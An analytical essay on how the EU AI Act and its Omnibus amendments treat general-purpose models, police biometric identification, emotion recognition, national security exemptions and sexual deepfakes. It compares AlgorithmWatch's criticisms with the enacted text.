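People can use the right to complain now, but only about rules that already apply, such as the bans. The right to an explanation is of doubtful use because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk will not apply until December 2027. A rejected claimant could argue that a system only needs to be listed in Annex III, but the exemption for older systems would be another obstacle. Until a court decides otherwise, data protection law is the safer basis for demanding an explanation, at least when a decision is fully automated.

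The EU database for registration has apparently been delayed until the second half of 2027, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The same report says the Omnibus left the registration duty unchanged, so companies may have had to register since August 2026.

A trial version of the database is online. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes it as the official database, but the page is marked "POC", presumably for proof of concept. In August 2026 the Commission's *Deployments* listed 22 uses of high-risk systems. These look like test data, because one deployer is named "Demo Deployer" and a "Stockholm Border Control Agency" appears to use an agriculture monitor. The public therefore still has no working register of the kind AlgorithmWatch had campaigned for since 2021.

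### General-purpose models

The rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay them. Besides the documentation and training-data summaries agreed in December 2023, all providers must have a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on their models. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

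The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold set in the December deal. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Besides the testing, risk reduction and incident reporting already agreed in 2023, providers of such models must simulate attacks on them and protect them against theft and tampering. The Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which partly answers AlgorithmWatch's objection that size is a poor measure of danger. Training runs have grown since the deal, so the stricter duties now cover many more models.

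The rules on energy are more limited. A provider's technical documentation must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. AlgorithmWatch and its partners called this a crucial first step in April 2024, but wanted policies that also covered water and minerals. They had complained that environmental data was a corporate secret. Companies can still largely keep it secret, because they must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

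The Act also does little for the other people Spielkamp had in mind. It gives click workers no specific protection, and individuals no right to an explanation from a model's developer. It makes companies along the supply chain only partly accountable. Once the postponed rules apply, if someone turns another company's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original company must help the new provider with documentation and technical access. The European Parliament and Council made these duties more specific in the Omnibus and added fines for breaking them. But the original company does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The researchers whose recommendations AlgorithmWatch endorsed in April 2023 had warned about this kind of disclaimer.

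Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, with powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

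Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, so a release with a new name may still benefit from this grace period.

"Rather minimal" was a fair description of the lower tier, which consists mostly of paperwork, but it understated the upper tier, where a provider must act on the risks it finds and the Commission can take its model off the market.

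## What became of the bans and security exemptions it criticised

The member states kept most of the exceptions AlgorithmWatch criticised in December 2023, but the enacted AI Act is stricter on police than AlgorithmWatch's later summaries suggest. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Police may scan a crowd for a suspect only if their country has passed a law allowing it. None of the Act's conditions apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

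### What the governments asked for and what they got

During the last trilogue the Council presented a list of the changes it wanted, mostly to Article 5, and netzpolitik.org printed it in full in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. The table compares the list with the Parliament's position and the final law.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's list, December 2023 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
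| Live identification by police in public | Full ban | Legal for three purposes, including searches for suspects of 19 types of crime | Legal for much the same purposes, with 16 types of crime |
| Retrospective identification | Legal with a court's authorisation | Legal as a high-risk use; deployers notify the authorities | Legal as a high-risk use; police need authorisation, except to first identify a suspect |
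| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Same as the Council's list |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Ban unless the person consents | Ban unless the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban, with an exception for sorting datasets that police may also use |
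| Predictive policing | Ban where it profiles people | Ban on investigating someone solely because of a prediction | Ban on predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |

The final ban on emotion recognition is almost word for word the Council's version, going by the text of Article 5 that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes online. The governments also got their exceptions for live identification, but not every detail they wanted. The European Commission's *Annex II*, the final list of crimes, no longer includes computer crime, arson or trafficking in cultural goods. The law gives police 24 hours to request permission in an emergency, not the 48 the Council had wanted.

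France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries had pushed for a longer list of crimes, according to minutes from late November 2023. The minutes are among more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors that Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed for the journalism network Investigate Europe in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*.

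In a few places the final law is looser than the Council's list. The list required a judge to approve each live search, but under the law an independent administrative authority can also approve one. The list would also have let the Commission open inquiries into how countries used live searches, while Article 5 only provides for annual reports. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat is enough to justify a search under the law, although the Parliament had described the deal as covering only a "specific and present" one.

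The Parliament did better on predictive policing. Under the Council's wording, police could have scored the whole population as long as they did not investigate anyone on the score alone. The law bans the scoring itself if it rests solely on profiling. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a police tool that rates children's risk of future violence partly by the ratings of their siblings and friends, which is probably illegal. But the word "solely" means police can avoid the ban by adding other evidence, although the Commission says this must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Software that predicts where burglaries will happen also remains legal, unless a neighbourhood's rating feeds into the rating of a person who lives there.

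### A live search for a robbery suspect

Suppose police are looking for a man who robbed a jeweller at gunpoint. They have his photograph and a tip that he will leave from the city's main station on Friday afternoon, and they want to compare the face of everyone in the station with the photograph. They have to meet these conditions:

1. Their country must have a law that allows live searches for suspects of this crime. Armed robbery is on the EU's list, but it must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. A search for a shoplifter would be illegal everywhere in the EU.
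2. The police must have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment. It has to cover the suspect, the people in the database used for comparison, and passers-by.
3. They must have registered the system in the EU database.
4. A judge or independent authority must approve this particular search. The police have to show that it is necessary and proportionate, and limit it to a certain place, time and person.
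5. If the system finds a match, the police may not arrest the man on that basis alone. They must also report the search to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority.

If the tip arrives an hour before the train leaves, police can start without approval or registration. They must request approval within 24 hours, and if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. They cannot postpone the impact assessment, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds because a force writes it in general terms before first using the system. The European Commission expected police to do the assessment even before the general duty to assess high-risk systems applied, so the AI Omnibus's delay of that duty should not affect this requirement.

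These rules also limit whom police can look for. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, police may not scan everyone entering a city festival in the hope of catching people with outstanding warrants. The scan can be legal if police have a photograph of a specific man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he will be there. Even then, the system scans every other visitor, so the conditions do not resolve AlgorithmWatch's basic objection.

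They do show that AlgorithmWatch was wrong to say that the deal "legalized" such searches. According to the Commission, Article 5 gives police no legal basis for a live search, and where no national law permits one, it has been illegal since February 2025. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* overstated the ban, at least in its headline. The joint analysis that AlgorithmWatch published with its allies in April 2024 was more accurate in saying that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some uses. Governments that want live searches now have a template for a national law. Police also need authorisation under Article 5 only for each search, not for installing suitable cameras in a station. Once the cameras are there, it may be harder to argue against using them.

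The ban is also limited by who uses the technology and where. It covers police and organisations acting on their behalf, so a shop that runs face recognition for its own purposes falls under data protection law and the high-risk rules instead. Prisons and border checkpoints do not count as public spaces, though the street leading to a checkpoint normally does. Maggiore and colleagues found in the minutes that Greece's ambassador had demanded the exclusion in November 2023.

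### Searches of recordings

In December 2023 AlgorithmWatch warned of "further erosion" while officials finished the text, and it was right about retrospective identification. The first reports of the deal said that police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The final rule, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, refers to any "criminal offence". Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) pointed out the change in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* on the day of the Parliament's final vote, though they described the lost restriction as one to "serious cross-border offenses". Since there was no finished text in December, it is hard to say exactly what the negotiators had agreed, but both accounts mention serious crimes and the law does not.

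The final rule is still stricter than the Council's list, which required only notification. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They must limit the search to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They do not need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. For example, if a shop's camera films a theft, police can apparently run the thief's face through a database to get a name without authorisation. Identifying unknown people is one of the most obvious reasons to use such a system, so the exception could cover much of its everyday use.

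Police also may not search recordings in an "untargeted way", without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person. They could not film a peaceful demonstration and later identify everyone just to see who came, but they could search the footage for someone who had broken a window. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi objected that a vague "threat" of an offence might be enough. Their concern is fair because the text covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat even if the threatened offence is not serious.

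A year later, AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) stated that suspicion of any crime was enough to justify a retrospective search. This is right about how minor the crime can be, but it omits the authorisation requirement and the ban on untargeted searches. The joint analysis of April 2024 had also criticised the threshold as lower than under EU data protection law. The lower threshold matters less than it seems, because Article 26 leaves the data protection rules for police in place, so police must comply with both those rules and the Act.

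Live and retrospective searches differ partly in timing. Under the Commission's guidelines, the delay is long enough to make a search retrospective at least when the person has probably left the place. Scanning visitors as they enter a concert is a live search, while using the footage afterwards to identify an attacker is a retrospective one. The AI Omnibus postponed Article 26 along with other high-risk rules, so police will presumably not need the new authorisation for retrospective searches before December 2027. Until then, data protection law and national law are the main limits on these searches.

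### Sorting people and reading their emotions

AlgorithmWatch's least accurate claim is in its February 2025 summary, which says the ban on biometric categorisation, or inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from bodily data, "does not apply to law enforcement authorities". The ban does apply to them, but Article 5 makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission reads this as permission to sort data. For example, police who seize images of child abuse can filter them by eye colour, scars or tattoos to identify victims and suspects. On this reading, a police force that bought software to guess protesters' religion from their faces would break the ban.

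The wording is poor enough to explain the mistake, and Maggiore and colleagues also concluded that police would be free to use such systems. A government could argue that the last phrase covers more than datasets. The Commission's guidelines would not settle the dispute, because they are non-binding and the final interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). But AlgorithmWatch presented the widest reading as fact. The joint analysis of April 2024 contained a different mistake. It described the ban as covering only workplaces and schools, but that limit applies to emotion recognition.

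France had wanted a broader exception. In a document of 24 November 2023, its government called it "very important" to be able to search for violent extremists by signs of religion or political opinion, such as a badge. France may not have needed the exception for this, because the Commission does not count sorting people by clothing or accessories as biometric categorisation. The Commission's examples include scarves and crosses. The ban therefore does not stop police from using software to find everyone in a crowd who wears a particular political badge, though other laws might.

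AlgorithmWatch was right that police and border authorities would still be allowed to use emotion recognition, including on asylum seekers. Their use is subject to the high-risk rules once those rules apply. According to the minutes of 29 November 2023, the ambassadors of Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia all criticised extending bans to law enforcement. The workplace ban is also slightly narrower than AlgorithmWatch's summary suggests. The summary includes tiredness among the emotional states that employers may not infer, but the Commission treats fatigue as a physical state, which the ban does not cover.

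The Commission must review the list of bans every year. In the first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most participating member states saw no need for changes. Several of the organisations and individuals consulted wanted a ban on emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules were too weak to protect people. Those rules did not yet apply, so it was unlikely to have such evidence. The Commission flagged the subject for further consideration.

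There has also been little chance to see how well the bans work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action in the bans' first year. It dates the power to enforce them to August 2025, while the Commission's review dates the enforcement rules to August 2026. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover.

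### National security and the closed register

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they are used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public authority or a private company. The Council's leaked list had excluded only military and defence systems outright, and said only that member states would keep their powers over national security. The Council's public account of the December deal was similar. The explicit exclusion of national security systems may therefore be another case of the erosion AlgorithmWatch feared, although the Council had wanted a broad exemption since 2022.

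According to the minutes, France's representative said at a meeting on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. A source on the Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the toughest fights, "and we lost it".

The exemption would not cover police looking for the jewel robber, because that is ordinary law enforcement. If an intelligence service used the same software solely to protect national security, the Act would require no approval from a judge, impact assessment or registration. The Act would apply if police later used the service's system to investigate crimes. Maggiore and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that police could freely target climate protests if they had security concerns,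 because a concern does not exempt a system that also serves normal police work. However, the joint analysis pointed out that there are no clear national procedures for checking whether a government's claim of national security is genuine. This is a serious weakness because the rule depends on a system's purpose.

AlgorithmWatch and its allies also argued that the exemption conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, and that governments should have to justify each exception under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made the same argument to Maggiore and colleagues. She cited judgments from 2020 and 2022 on telecommunications companies that kept customer data for national security reasons. She said the court held that EU law still bound the companies and that the state had to justify a narrow exception.

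This argument probably works better against a particular use of the exemption than against the exemption itself. In the telecommunications cases, governments wanted an exception from EU rules that already covered the companies, whereas lawmakers wrote this exclusion into the AI Act itself. A court could read "exclusively" narrowly or find that other EU laws forbid a certain use, but it would have to go further to apply the Act to a system that its text excludes.

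The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. He told Maggiore and colleagues that it is wrong to think that "because there are exceptions then things are allowed", since national constitutions also protect people's rights. He is right that a practice outside the Act can still be unlawful. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answered that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain. The AI Act's main safeguards were meant to work before a system harmed anyone, and constitutional courts rarely intervene that early.

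Police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database and provide less information than other deployers, which makes the systems harder to challenge. The leaked list already contained this arrangement. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi objected that it would keep the public from learning what kinds of systems these authorities use, in areas where decisions "can be a matter of life or death".

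Police have good reason to hide which suspect they are looking for and where, but that does not seem to justify hiding the fact that a border agency owns an emotion recognition system. The rules on live searches already make this distinction, since police must report each search to regulators but can leave out sensitive operational data. The Commission must also publish annual figures on live searches and has promised to put the national laws that permit them online. Outsiders should therefore be able to learn which countries allow live searches, but can expect to learn much less about the other systems that police and border authorities use.

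### The campaign for a German ban

Countries can pass stricter laws on both live and retrospective identification. In March 2024, AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations asked the German government in an open letter for a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance, reminding the governing parties of the promise in their coalition treaty. Only weeks earlier, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024) had reported that Germany and France were raising last-minute objections to the Act, including on law enforcement.

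Under the Commission's later interpretation, live police searches would remain illegal in Germany without a new ban, as long as the country passed no law allowing them. An explicit ban would matter more for searches of recordings, and for private companies and other authorities, which Article 5 does not cover. It would also be harder for a later government to reverse quietly.

The German debate has since extended to proposals to let police search for faces online, and AlgorithmWatch published a technical study on face databases in 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. AlgorithmWatch gives the search engines Clearview AI and PimEyes as examples. According to the Commission's guidelines, biometric identification is impossible without a database to compare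 a face with. For police to find an unknown person anywhere on the web, someone must first collect a very large number of other people's faces. A law allowing the search would not remove the EU's ban on building the database through indiscriminate collection.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The AI Omnibus added a ban to Article 5 that applies from 2 December 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's consent. The amending law, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

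AlgorithmWatch had supported a ban during the negotiations. In April 2026, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that existing EU rules mostly dealt with how platforms spread such images, and that the companies behind the tools should also be responsible. But they wanted the ban to cover only systems without reasonable safeguards. No developer can guarantee that users will never get around its restrictions, and a broad ban could make open-source developers liable for what strangers do with their models. If someone removes a model's safeguards and builds a "nudifying" app on it, they wanted that person to be liable instead of the original developer. They also asked for a precise definition of consent and an exclusion for images of people who do not exist. The final text partly meets these last two requests by requiring freely given consent and covering only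 identifiable people.

After the deal on the Omnibus, AlgorithmWatch and its allies called the harm "real and severe" but objected that lawmakers had added the ban at the last minute to a law presented as technical simplification, even though the Act has its own procedure for reviewing the bans. This objection is only partly convincing. The annual review can recommend a new ban, but changing Article 5 always takes new legislation, and the Omnibus was already before the Parliament and the Council. AlgorithmWatch had a better point about priorities, since lawmakers had reopened the list of bans but still left border authorities free to use emotion recognition on migrants and European companies free to export systems that are illegal in the EU.
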